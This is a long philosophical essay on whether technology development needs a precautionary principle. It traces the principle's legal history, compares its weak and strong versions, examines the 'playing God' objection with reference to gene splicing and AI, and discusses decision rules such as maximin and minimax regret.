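# Does technology development need a precautionary principle?

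## What a precautionary principle says and where it came from

A precautionary principle is a rule that calls for protective action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. The idea began in environmental law, and governments have since applied it to food, medicines and genetically modified organisms. Its wording varies across treaties, statutes and campaign statements. Some versions require little of governments, while others, read literally, would prohibit any activity whose effects nobody fully understands.

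Every version of the precautionary principle addresses what regulators should do when a new technology may do grave harm but the evidence is incomplete. Laboratory animals might have fallen ill when nobody knows whether people would, or a model might predict damage that nobody has yet observed. Regulators can act now and risk restricting something harmless, or wait for better evidence and risk allowing serious damage. Waiting is worst where harm is slow to appear. Some effects surface only ten or twenty years after exposure, or in later generations. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, noted in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) that people can reduce a risk of that kind only at the time of exposure, which may be long before anyone can prove the link.

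### From German clean-air law to international texts

"Precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in which *Vorsorge* means roughly foresight, or provision for the future. According to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, Germany wrote the principle into its clean-air legislation in the 1960s and 1970s, and the idea reached English-language documents in 1982. *Precautionary principle*, by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), says the federal government made it a guiding principle of environmental policy in a 1976 report and again in guidelines of 1986.

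In those guidelines, the federal government addressed pollutants in air, water and soil (Bundesregierung, 1986). A European inventory then in preparation was expected to list about 98,000 chemical substances, and scientists had adequate knowledge of the long-term effects of low doses on people for only a few. In many cases nobody could calculate the risk exactly, and the government concluded that gaps in knowledge must not lead it to give up precautionary policy. It also gave chemistry part of the credit for a rough doubling of European life expectancy over 200 years, and it called a return to pre-industrial conditions neither possible nor desirable. It proposed reducing emissions step by step as technology improved.

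International bodies took the idea up in very different strengths. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a World Charter for Nature in 1982, under which activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Ministers of the North Sea states were milder in 1987, when they accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. By 1990, as the European Commission recounts, they were promising action on persistent and toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". (The words "to prove" leave it open whether they meant no evidence at all or only no proof.)

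The version diplomats know best is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The conventions on climate change and biological diversity, also from 1992, contain similar language.

A more demanding version of the principle came from outside government. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the participants thought most existing law cleaned up damage when it should have prevented it. When a product did harm, the victims had to prove that the product was responsible, which was hard. The statement the participants agreed on is not legally binding, but it has become a standard example of strict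 precaution.

The European Union had a more practical problem by 2000, because its treaty based environmental policy on the precautionary principle without defining it. In a 1998 case about the ban on British beef exports during the BSE epidemic, the EU's top court had ruled that EU institutions could take protective measures before it was fully clear whether a health risk was real or how serious it was. The European Commission also worried that governments would use precaution to disguise trade protection. It responded with a procedure in which officials begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as they can get. Whether to act is then a political decision, and the options include doing nothing, paying for research and warning the public. Any measure must meet several tests, including that it be proportionate to the threat and reviewed as the science develops.

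### Weak and strong versions

Much of the later argument is about the differences between the Rio and Wingspread wordings. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The Wingspread participants wrote that when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They added that the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

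Steel reports in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that philosophers have divided such wordings into three conditions. The harm condition specifies how bad the possible harm must be, the knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence must be, and the remedy condition specifies what must then be done. Four of the texts compare as follows.

| Text | Harm | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
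| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Any potential adverse effect | Effects not fully understood | The activity does not proceed |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on that ground |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
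| Commission communication, 2000 | Potentially dangerous effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern, after a preliminary scientific evaluation | A proportionate, reviewable measure, or a decision not to act |

Rio and Wingspread treat scientific uncertainty in nearly the same way, since both apply when the science is incomplete. They differ in the harm that triggers them and in what they then require. Rio's Principle 15 only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing action. A government can still postpone a measure because it costs too much, and the principle does not specify which measure to choose. The Wingspread wording creates a duty to act, places the burden of proof on the developer and, unlike Rio, sets no threshold for how serious the harm must be.

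The usual distinction is between weak and strong versions of the principle. In a weak version, lack of certainty does not justify inaction. In a strong version, lack of certainty is itself a reason to act, or else the developer must first show that the product is safe. Critics object to both versions, in what Steel calls the dilemma objection. They argue that the weak version is trivial, since no reasonable person waits for complete certainty, and that the strong version undermines itself, since precautions carry risks too.

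The labels are rough, though. The Wingspread Statement doesn't specify how large a precautionary measure has to be, and a warning label might satisfy its first sentence. The European Commission's position is weak for most products and strong for a few. The drafters at Rio and Wingspread agreed that certainty is unnecessary but didn't specify how much evidence is enough. This is a serious gap, because almost any activity raises some conceivable threat. The Commission partly filled it by asking for a scientific evaluation first. It also told officials to take account of the views of a credible and reputable minority of scientists.

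### Four jobs for one principle

A single scale from weak to strong also hides differences in kind. MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, compared nine published formulations and found that they called for different types of action. The legal scholar Harald Hohmann had earlier placed reversal of the burden of proof at the extreme end of the scale, beyond every ordinary restriction. MacLeod thought this was a mistake, because a rule about who must prove what may or may not lead to a restriction, and the rule itself can be mild or severe. It might require a developer to show only that the risks are not unreasonable, or to show that no harm at all will follow. Combining MacLeod's classification with Steel's gives four functions that a precautionary principle can serve.

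A precautionary principle can be a rule for choosing between options. Most of MacLeod's nine formulations are of this sort, and a regulator would use one to decide whether to ban a substance, limit it or leave it alone. Defenders of such rules disagree about how to rank the options. Some favour maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Others favour minimax regret, which means working out how far each option could fall short of the best that could have been achieved, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Steel points out that the two can conflict. In an invented example, a new pesticide brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 10 if it is not, while a ban brings 0 either way. Maximin favours the ban, because 0 is better than a loss of 10. Minimax regret favours the pesticide, because it could fall short of the best outcome by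 only 10, while the ban could fall short by 100.

The principle's second job is to assign the burden of proof, which decides who loses when neither side can prove its case. The main texts disagree on this. The Wingspread participants put the burden on the proponent from the start. In German practice, as the Umweltbundesamt describes it, the state may act on plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever causes the risk must then refute them. According to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's summary of the European Commission's guidance, the burden in the European Union usually lies with consumers and their associations. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, which need prior approval. For these, lawmakers have reversed the burden, so a substance counts as hazardous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission was willing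 to extend that arrangement case by case but refused to make it a general rule.

A precautionary principle can also set the standard of evidence. A scientist testing whether a chemical causes cancer can wrongly call a harmless chemical harmful (a false positive) or a harmful one harmless (a false negative). For a given body of data, reducing the risk of one error usually increases the risk of the other. MacLeod presents conventional scientific method as guarding mainly against false positives, and advocates of "precautionary science" want to reverse that priority. In policy, a false positive can lead to a false alarm, where something is restricted but proves harmless, and a false negative can lead to a missed warning, where something is left unrestricted but proves harmful.

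People disagree about whether scientists should apply the precautionary principle at all. Scientists already build in caution, for instance when they set an acceptable daily intake well below the dose that the data would support. The European Commission distinguished this practice from the precautionary principle, which it reserved for the decision-makers who receive the scientists' advice. Steel describes the opposing argument, that scientists already make a value judgment when they declare a technology safe, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

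The last job is to govern how decisions are made without dictating the result. Steel calls a principle that does this a meta-rule. Principle 15 fits that description fairly well, since it rules out one argument but leaves the choice open. The Wingspread Statement also requires that the process be open, informed and democratic, include the people whom the activity could affect, and examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. A legislature could adopt all of these requirements and still leave the burden of proof with the public. So a person who favours "the precautionary principle" in one of these senses may not disagree with a person who rejects it in another.

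### Prevention and cost-benefit analysis

Prevention deals with harms that people already understand. German law distinguishes it from precaution by foreseeability. The Umweltbundesamt explains that the principle of danger prevention already requires authorities to stop environmental damage that is foreseeable with a reasonable degree of probability. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam above a town needs only this principle to justify a repair. Precaution applies earlier, while the nature, extent, probability or cause of the damage is still uncertain. The European treaty also listed precaution and preventive action as separate principles, and MacLeod says a duty to prevent "known or foreseeable harm" is plainly not precautionary.

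The line between precaution and prevention depends on what is known, so further research can move a case across it. Research may confirm the danger, which turns the precaution into ordinary prevention, or rule it out, which removes the reason for the restriction. The European Commission therefore treated precautionary measures as provisional. They had no fixed end date and would last as long as the science required, and the Commission wanted research to continue in the meantime.

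The precautionary principle differs less from cost-benefit analysis than campaigners on either side suggest. Cost-benefit analysis adds up the expected gains and losses of each option, weighting each by its probability, and it can justify great caution. Suppose a false alarm would cause a loss A, a missed warning would cause a loss M, and the probability that the technology is harmful is p. The expected loss is pM from allowing the technology and (1 − p)A from restricting it, so restriction is better when p is greater than A/(A + M). If M is 99 times A, cost-benefit analysis favors restriction whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%, even without a precautionary principle.

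The problem arises when nobody can estimate p. The Bundesregierung thought this was normal for chemicals, whose risks and wider benefits mostly could not be measured. According to SEHN, the Wingspread participants believed that analysts resolved this uncertainty in favour of developers and their new products. The European Commission kept cost-benefit analysis where "appropriate and feasible", as part of a wider comparison that also considers public acceptability and gives health protection more weight than economic considerations. Principle 15's "cost-effective" requirement is more modest than either approach. Measures must provide protection at a reasonable price, but nobody has to show that their benefits exceed their costs.

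Several kinds of evidence bear on whether technology development needs a rule of this kind, which the texts alone cannot answer. Some people object to certain technologies because they believe humans should not have the power those technologies give them, and if they are right, the knowledge condition hardly matters. Philosophical argument can test whether the worst outcome deserves extra weight and whether a strong rule gives coherent advice. Mathematical models can estimate the benefits and harms of a delay, given their assumptions. Experiments and surveys can show which risks people will accept, a matter that the European Commission called "eminently political". The history of earlier technologies contains both false alarms and missed warnings, and the balance between them matters a good deal. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, the evidence includes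 the developers' own safety policies, their conduct when risks appeared, and the public dispute over whether they should slow down.

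## What the "playing God" objection means and whether it holds

Many people oppose a new technology without claiming that it will hurt anyone. They say its makers are "playing God", meaning taking on a role or power that humans should not have. The complaint seems to have begun in medicine, over decisions such as who should receive scarce treatment. Critics have applied it to genetic engineering since the 1970s, and later to nanotechnology, climate engineering and AI. If they are right that humans should not hold some powers, proof that a technology is safe would not answer their objection, and the right response would be a ban rather than a precaution.

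Mizrahi, in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card*, sets the objection out as a short argument:

1. We should not, morally speaking, play God.
2. Using technology T amounts to playing God.
3. So we should not, morally speaking, use T.

The conclusion follows if "playing God" means the same thing in both premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true, which depends on what the phrase means. Readers can easily take it to mean "reckless pride" in the first premise, where almost everyone would agree with it, and "a large intervention in nature" in the second.

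### Is the phrase empty?

Some critics think the phrase "playing God" is meaningless. The science writer Philip Ball, whom Mizrahi quotes, called it a "cliché mouthed mindlessly" in 2010. In *Playing God*, Simons collects similar verdicts from philosophers, including William Grey's complaint that it obscures more than it clarifies. A few scientists and ethicists have taken the phrase as a compliment. The bioethicist Joseph Fletcher wrote "Let's play God" in 1974, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, asked in 2003 who would play God if scientists didn't.

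Ball's charge is fair for many headlines. But a phrase used in several senses is ambiguous rather than meaningless, and separating the senses removes the ambiguity. At least five arguments are called the "playing God" objection, and they differ in what they would rule out and in how strong they are.

### Acts that belong to God

In June 1980 the general secretaries of the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the US Catholic Conference wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gene splicing*. They saw "a new era of fundamental danger" and complained that the government had no policy on "those who would play God". Read literally, that phrase suggests that God has reserved certain acts for himself, including making new forms of life. On this argument, genetic engineers do wrong by making new forms of life,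 however well things turn out.

The letter itself was more cautious. It acknowledged that genetic engineering might do good, and it opened with questions about who would control the experiments, who would benefit and who would bear any harm. The President's Commission, a federal bioethics panel, answered these questions in *Splicing Life* (1982). The Commission asked the three organisations to explain what was specifically theological about their concern, and each appointed scholars to reply. None of the scholars thought that gene splicing usurped a power belonging to God. They described human beings as, in some sense, co-creators with God, and said people have a duty to use their abilities for human benefit. They were worried about particular uses of the technique rather than the technique itself. The Commission added that rejecting a possible cure for hereditary disease would itself raise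 serious ethical problems.

Other religious authorities took a similar position. Pope John Paul II told a scientific meeting in 1982 that he supported gene splicing to help people with chromosomal diseases, though he condemned experimental manipulation of human embryos. The National Council of Churches (1986) called genetic engineering one of the most significant scientific achievements in history, but noted that it raised new theological questions about the identity and value of humans.

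This is good evidence against the theological argument, because much of it comes from the people who had raised the alarm. It is still only the opinion of scholars chosen by three American bodies, and another tradition might have a real prohibition. A general feeling that power over life belongs to God isn't enough to establish one. The pope's prohibition is more specific. It covers embryos, rests on a claim about the dignity of human life from conception, and doesn't depend on the phrase "playing God".

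Another problem is knowing what God wants. Kirkham (2006), in *'Playing God' and 'Vexing Nature'*, draws on Plato's *Euthyphro* to argue that people who claim to know this are playing God themselves. An atheist also has no reason to accept the "playing God" objection, which is a serious drawback in a rule for public regulation.

The Monitor article criticized the congressional hearings on the Commission's report for dwelling on how to proceed with human genetic engineering rather than whether to proceed. The Commission had already considered whether to proceed and decided in favor, largely because nobody had given it a reason not to.

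### Nature's limits

In the secular version of the objection, nature rather than God sets limits on what people may do, and the new technology is wrong because it breaches them. The bioethicist John Harris, whom Kirkham quotes at length, gave the standard reply when he argued that if disturbing the natural order were wrong, the practice of medicine would be wicked, since vaccines and antibiotics exist to disturb it.

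The President's Commission asked what "interfering with nature" could mean. If it means causing changes that would not otherwise have happened, then an optician who prescribes glasses interferes with nature. If it means breaking nature's laws, nobody can do it, because everything, including gene splicing, follows those laws. The Commission noted that some believers hold that only God can break them, so it would be arrogant to suppose that a biologist could. The remaining possibility is that gene splicing goes against nature's purposes. Anyone who argues this has to say what those purposes are and how we know them, and none of the religious scholars offered to explain either.

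Critics of gene splicing often objected that it crossed the boundary between species. The Commission replied that farmers had long bred mules from asses and horses, and tangelos from tangerines and grapefruit, and that DNA sometimes moves between species without human help. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had asked whether anyone had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years". But evolution has no plan, and a trait that helped animals survive can kill their descendants when conditions change. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer made a better argument, warning that a great increase in transfers of DNA between species might be dangerous even though a few happen naturally. His argument is about consequences and doesn't depend on the idea that breaching nature's limits is wrong in itself.

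Kirkham thinks Harris dismisses the objection too easily. Overuse of antibiotics has bred resistant bacteria, so a sensible person might believe that leaving nature alone often works better than intervening. Parents who vaccinate their children can also consider this a proper thing for humans to do and still think other interventions improper. She is right that accepting some medicine doesn't commit anyone to accepting all technology. But those parents need some way to tell proper interventions from improper ones, and past attempts to do this have a poor record. Tertullian, a Christian writer born around the year 160, argued that dyeing cloth was a sin but weaving it was not because, on Kirkham's account, dye altered an essential property of what God had made, while weaving only rearranged the fibres. In a seventeenth-century poem by Andrew Marvell, a mower complains of "forbidden mixtures"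 in gardens, meaning grafted fruit trees, which hardly anyone minds now. Kirkham concedes that "unnatural" may often mean only "unfamiliar", and that people have used the word to justify the mistreatment of homosexuals.

Nobody has explained, in terms of nature alone, why medicine stays within nature's limits and some newer technology does not. A person who accepts vaccines and rejects cloning may still be right, but the reason has to be something else, such as the purpose of the act, its risks, or how it treats the people and animals involved.

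### Power without foresight

Unlike a god, people who remake living things usually don't know what will happen. This suggests a better argument, that people should not use a power whose results they can neither foresee nor control. On this argument, they should not use the new technology, or not yet, because it gives them such a power.

The Commission thought this was the rational core of the complaint. It recalled the stories of Frankenstein, the sorcerer's apprentice and the golem, a servant whom a rabbi was said to have made from dust. In each story someone tries to gain control over the world and ends up with less. The Commission saw a similar risk in gene splicing. Unlike a mule, which is sterile, an engineered organism may reproduce, so a mistake can multiply beyond anyone's control. *Splicing Life* does not treat this risk as a reason to abandon genetic engineering, but it warns that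 people who underestimate their own ignorance will some day suffer for it. On this reading, playing God is wrong because of what might happen, so better knowledge could remove the wrong.

Mizrahi has worked the idea out most fully. In the Western tradition God is by definition all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. To play God is to pretend to be these things, and so to act as if a technology could not escape us, surprise us or tempt us. To find out whether using T amounts to playing God, Mizrahi would ask three critical questions:

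- Could T get out of human control?
- Could T have consequences that humans do not foresee?
- Could humans misuse or abuse T?

The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the argument against T. Three yeses are a good reason to hold off until people better understand how T could go seriously wrong, though other evidence can outweigh it. An atheist can use the questions too, since they require only the concept of God. The answers also help people choose a remedy. If misuse is the only problem, legislators should write rules against it, but if the technology might escape control, it needs safety engineering.

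The word "could" makes it too easy to answer yes to these questions. People can misuse a kitchen knife, and most important inventions have had effects that nobody foresaw, so nearly every technology will get at least two yeses. The questions leave out how likely the harm is and, like the Wingspread Statement, how bad it would have to be. A yes also doesn't show that anyone is pretending, since researchers who build sealed laboratories because they expect accidents are taking their ignorance seriously.

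Simons asks how much power and knowledge would be enough, since nobody will ever be omniscient and the things people cannot control change from century to century. He considers the philosopher Mark Bedau's answer that living systems evolve and have emergent properties, meaning behaviour that appears only in the whole and is hard to predict from the parts. Perhaps nobody can ever foresee what an engineered organism will do, in which case such technologies deserve special suspicion. Simons objects that Bedau's defenders would have to show that this difficulty is permanent and does not affect all technology alike.

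Another critic, the philosopher John Weckert, thinks the phrase is redundant on this reading, because if the objection rests only on possible consequences, "playing God" adds nothing to cost-benefit analysis or the precautionary principle. Mizrahi replies that his argument compares human beings with the concept of God and makes no claim that one thing will cause another. I don't doubt the distinction, but the comparison gives the same result for every technology, because humans are never omniscient.

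A technology is dangerous or safe because of what it may cause, so Weckert seems to be right about the logic. The questions are still useful for prompting developers to think about the answers when they would rather not.

Kirkham doubts that most people who use the phrase "playing God" are talking about risk. In a 1985 British survey on new food technologies, 70 per cent of respondents called genetic engineering morally wrong, while only 27 per cent found it frightening. People also keep calling an act "playing God" after it has turned out well. Mizrahi could accept all this, since he says he is describing how people ought to use the argument, not how they do.

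### Hubris and the sense of a gift

In Kirkham's own reading, the objection accuses the person who acts of hubris, the Greek word for the pride of someone who oversteps their place. The argument is that acting from such pride is wrong, and that the people developing the technology do act from it, so they act wrongly. Because the charge is about what sort of person would want to do such a thing, a good outcome doesn't cancel it, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely was still reckless.

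The political philosopher Michael Sandel made a related argument about genetic enhancement in 2007. In a passage that Simons quotes, he warned that the genetic revolution might erode our appreciation of the "gifted character of human powers and achievements", and that humility, responsibility and solidarity would change as a result. People who can design talents, he feared, would stop seeing them as gifts. Sandel is concerned more with moral attitudes than with health or safety, but his argument still rests on a prediction that enhancement would erode those attitudes, which evidence could help to settle.

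Simons finds it artificial to read the objection as a criticism of the inventor's character, because people who call a technology unnatural seem to be talking about the technology itself. A more serious problem is that regulators cannot use an argument about motives to decide which products to restrict. Two teams might develop the same gene therapy, one out of vanity and the other out of pity for the sick. The argument may still help regulators decide whom to trust, because an overconfident developer's safety assurances are less reliable and outsiders have more reason to check them.

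Other writers deny that mastery over nature is a vice. *If Creating AI Is 'Playing God,' Make the Most of It*, published by New Ideal, a site that promotes Ayn Rand's philosophy, notes that religious critics in the nineteenth century opposed anaesthesia on the ground that God had ordained pain in childbirth. If "playing God" means using knowledge to control nature and improve human life, the article argues, people should do it more often. That is a fair answer to anyone who objects to mastery as such. The article's other example helps its case less. Walter Freeman promoted a form of lobotomy in the United States despite poor results and criticism from more experienced colleagues, and hundreds of patients died needlessly. The article blames "criminally foolhardy ignorance", but Freeman dismissed colleagues who could have corrected him, which is close to what Kirkham means by hubris.

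### Disturbed categories

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a different explanation in *Playing God* (Prospect, 1999). He wrote it soon after scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, when governments were rushing to condemn human cloning. He found the usual objections (physical danger, unfair access for the rich and a loss of human variety) too weak to explain the revulsion. He also saw no difference in principle between curing a disease with engineered genes and curing one with penicillin.

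Dworkin answered that morality depends on a boundary between chance and choice, that is, between what God or evolution gives us and what we are responsible for doing with it. Genetic engineering would move that boundary. People can't take the same pride in looks they owe to a surgeon as in looks they were born with. Nobody is to blame for the genes we inherit, but children might blame parents who chose their genes for them. Dworkin noticed that people had also talked of playing God when physicists split the atom and when doctors learned to prolong dying, and that in both periods settled moral views had become uncertain. He thought people were afraid of "losing our grip on what is wrong".

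He did not think this fear justified a ban. If an old value depends on the assumption that nobody can choose a child's genes, and that assumption is now false, he thought people had to reconsider the value and that refusing to do so was cowardice.

Simons is more sympathetic to the fear. He points out that societies need sharp distinctions where the world has only gradual ones. Biologists and doctors find no exact point at which life ends, yet the law must treat a patient as either alive or dead, and it must define who counts as a person. Research could not settle such questions, so societies settle them by convention, and the conventions last longer when people do not see them as conventions. Religion traditionally gave these conventions their authority, and Simons thinks that scientists who "play God" are upsetting the distinctions and cannot replace them with new ones of equal authority.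 In 2007 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, accused the geneticist Craig Venter and his colleagues of having "breached a societal boundary" in trying to make synthetic life.

One could reply that a mere convention can't be a reason against anything. Simons answers that critics of one moral distinction must rely on others, so nobody can reject them all at once. He admits, though, that one can criticise a single distinction by relying on the others, which leaves the line between natural and artificial life open to challenge like any other. He does not claim that the playing-God objection is decisive. He advises supporters of a technology to offer stories and images that help people see it differently, since logical refutation rarely changes such views. He may be right, but a good story could win people over to a dangerous technology as easily as to a safe one.

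Both accounts explain well why people keep making the complaint, but they are weaker as reasons for restriction. Confusion about who is responsible for what, or about who counts as a person, is a real problem, and it gives legislatures a reason to settle those questions before a technology spreads. The Commission identified the hardest case, a creature partly human and partly animal. It asked whether people might breed such creatures as slaves, and it left open whether making one would be wrong in itself. Anyone who objected to making one would have to argue from what we owed the creature.

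### The objection applied to AI

Complaints about breaching nature's limits have little force against AI because, as Mizrahi notes, AI developers do not set out to intervene in nature directly. His own three questions apply easily to AI, since people may lose control of powerful systems, fail to predict what rapid development will bring, and misuse the data that the systems handle. His main example is autonomous weapons, and he distinguishes the danger that a weapon will act against its owners' wishes from the danger that someone will hack it.

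A Catholic writer reaches a similar position on religious grounds in Our Sunday Visitor's *Technology results in ‘playing God’ if it denies reality*, responding to a friend's claim that AI developers are playing God. The writer argues that Adam and Eve received the earth to develop it, so inventing things is better described as "playing humanity". In the writer's view, AI, like gene therapy, is not evil in itself. The fault lies in claiming a role we cannot fill, an idea the writer takes from the philosopher Joseph Vukov, and in expecting technology to solve every human problem. This one article does not settle Catholic teaching on AI, but it shifts the focus from the technology to the attitude of its makers, much as the religious scholars of 1982 did.

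The columnist Peggy Noonan directed the objection at AI's makers, writing in the Wall Street Journal that they want, "possibly unconsciously, to be God". New Ideal rightly objects that she offers no real evidence about anyone's unconscious desires. Even with such evidence, one would have to examine the systems themselves to learn whether they were dangerous.

In *Playing God*, Volkman argues that concern about hubris counts against restricting technology. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, had called for a moratorium on advanced AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Volkman agrees with Joy that nobody is wise enough to foresee the results. But he holds that it is unethical to see a way to improve things and not pursue it, and that claiming to know that the benefits are not worth the risks is also hubris. He would leave development to many free and independent people, so that no single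 group's mistake could harm everyone. This works when mistakes stay local, but if a technology's failure can reach everyone, as with an organism that spreads, more independent developers mean more chances for one of them to cause such a failure.

### Prohibition, precaution or neither

Only the theological and natural-order arguments would forbid a technology regardless of its consequences. The natural-order argument fails because it offers no standard that would forbid such a technology without also forbidding medicine. The theological argument can bind people who accept a specific religious prohibition, but it cannot justify a law to those who don't. The main religious scholars who examined gene splicing found no such prohibition.

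Only the argument from limited foresight supports precaution. To guide a decision, it needs a standard for how serious the harm must be and how strong the evidence for it, which Mizrahi's questions leave out. Hubris is a reason for outside checks on developers, and the disruption of existing categories is a reason to allow time for new laws, but neither shows that a technology is dangerous.

The Commission's recommendations followed this pattern. It observed that nobody had definitely proved gene splicing either dangerous or safe, so the decision whether to restrict research had depended on who bore the burden of proof. By 1982 regulators presumed that most of the research was safe, and opponents had to show otherwise. The Commission asked for fresh attention to risk as gene splicing moved from laboratories into factories, farms and hospitals, and for a standing oversight body that scientists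 would not dominate, but it did not ask regulators to reverse their presumption. It wanted the oversight body because gene splicing might profoundly affect human beings, though it said there was no immediate threat of harm.

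## Arguments for giving the worst outcome extra weight

Limited foresight is a reason to be careful with a powerful technology, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give a possible disaster against a likely benefit. Several philosophers have argued that the disaster should get more weight than its probability alone would justify.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made an early and influential case for giving the worst outcome extra weight in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argued that modern technology had changed the nature of human action. People could once harm only their neighbours or region, and they usually lived to see the results. Now they can alter the whole biosphere, and their ability to predict has not kept pace with their power. Forecasts about a new technology will therefore conflict, often with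 no way to tell in time which is right. In such cases, Jonas thought the bad forecast should outweigh the good one. He called his method the "heuristic of fear" because he thought people learn what they most need to protect by imagining its loss.

Jonas accepted that every action is partly a gamble, but held that no one has the right to risk humanity's existence. People who wrongly believe a bad forecast give up an improvement they could have lived without, while people who wrongly believe a good one may lose everything, including the chance to correct the mistake.

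He also saw that a successful warning looks false afterwards. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him saying that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", and that it would therefore be unjust to mock the alarmists when things turn out well. This is fair to people whose warnings others acted on, but the absence of a disaster can't show on its own whether the warning worked or was mistaken. To find out, one would have to look for places where nobody took the precaution.

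The main criticism of the heuristic is that anyone who keeps discounting evidence of safety will end up with a distorted picture of the world, which may eventually do more harm than good. John Harris and Søren Holm raised this objection in 2002, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Defenders reply that the extra weight belongs in regulation, which aims to avoid harm, rather than in ordinary science, which aims at truth. A regulator can believe that the chance of disaster is 2% and still think 2% is too high. This answers Harris and Holm, but Jonas's heuristic doesn't specify how much extra weight the regulator should give the bad forecast.

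### Gardiner's four conditions

Maximin is a poor general rule because it gives all the weight to the worst outcome. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first option is better because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, set out in 2006 to identify the cases where maximin is reasonable. He borrowed from John Rawls, who had used the rule to choose principles of justice for people who do not know what position they will hold in society. Gardiner's "Rawlsian core precautionary principle" applies maximin when four conditions hold:

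1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A householder gives up a premium she will hardly miss so that she can't be left with nothing after a fire. (The example fits the first condition badly, since insurers can estimate the chance of a fire quite well.)

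Suppose a government must decide whether to build a new technology. Building yields a gain of 100 if all goes well and a loss of 1,000 if it leads to ruin, while holding back yields a certain 10. If p is the probability of ruin, the expected value of building is

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p.

Building is worth more on average than holding back when p, the chance of ruin, is below 90/1,100, or about 8.2%. At a 1% chance of ruin, building is worth 89 on average, compared with 10 for holding back. Under maximin, the government compares a loss of 1,000 with a gain of 10 and holds back. It would do the same at a one-in-a-million chance, as long as ruin still counted as realistic.

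Whether it should use maximin here depends on Gardiner's conditions. The third holds as long as people can live acceptably on the 10. The first is harder to satisfy than it looks, because people who lack a reliable probability usually still have some information. If experts disagree about the probability but have good grounds for putting it below 5%, building has the higher expected value on every estimate in that range.

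The second condition is the doubtful one, because holding back means giving up 90. If the 90 is slightly better consumer goods, people may well care little about it. But if it includes a treatment for a common disease, they will care a great deal, and Gardiner's argument for maximin fails. This problem will recur, because the technologies people fear most are often the ones with the largest potential benefits.

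The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the condition confines the principle to trivial cases, and that it rules out climate policy because cutting emissions is so expensive. Gardiner replied in *Ethics and climate change* (2010) that a large sum of money may still buy little that matters. Suppose the world could avoid catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by accumulating luxury goods two years more slowly. The cost might be enormous, yet people could reasonably care little about it. He conceded that working out what counts as caring little would take substantial work in ethics. Another defender, Aldred, argues that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. That would justify holding back however large the forgone gain, but it is hard to maintain when the forgone gain also consists of people's lives.

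Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that Rawls's conditions apply to real policy. Rawls could stipulate that there were two clear options and that the worst result of one was tolerable. Governments considering rapid cuts in emissions don't know in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like, and the measures may carry catastrophic risks of their own. The payoff example is artificial in the same way, because it simply assumes that holding back yields 10 for certain.

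Gardiner may also be wrong that his principle identifies what all precaution has in common. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions about precaution better, and that no single formula can capture them. This objection doesn't show that maximin is unreasonable where Gardiner's conditions hold. Those conditions are useful even to people who reject the principle, because they turn a dispute about attitudes into four questions about the case at hand.

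### Hansson on the limits of maximin

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, examined maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and concluded that people must apply it to the precaution as well as to the threat. In one of his examples, a lake is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary or fail, and in every case would harm land animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the total for a failed treatment is −17, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore recommends leaving the lake alone, even though the treatment may be the only thing that could save it.

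Minimax regret favours treatment here, as it favoured the pesticide in Steel's example. Hansson nonetheless considers doing nothing the precautionary choice, because the treatment could make a bad situation worse. His position is consistent, but many supporters of precaution want to protect the lake and would find doing nothing a strange way to protect it.

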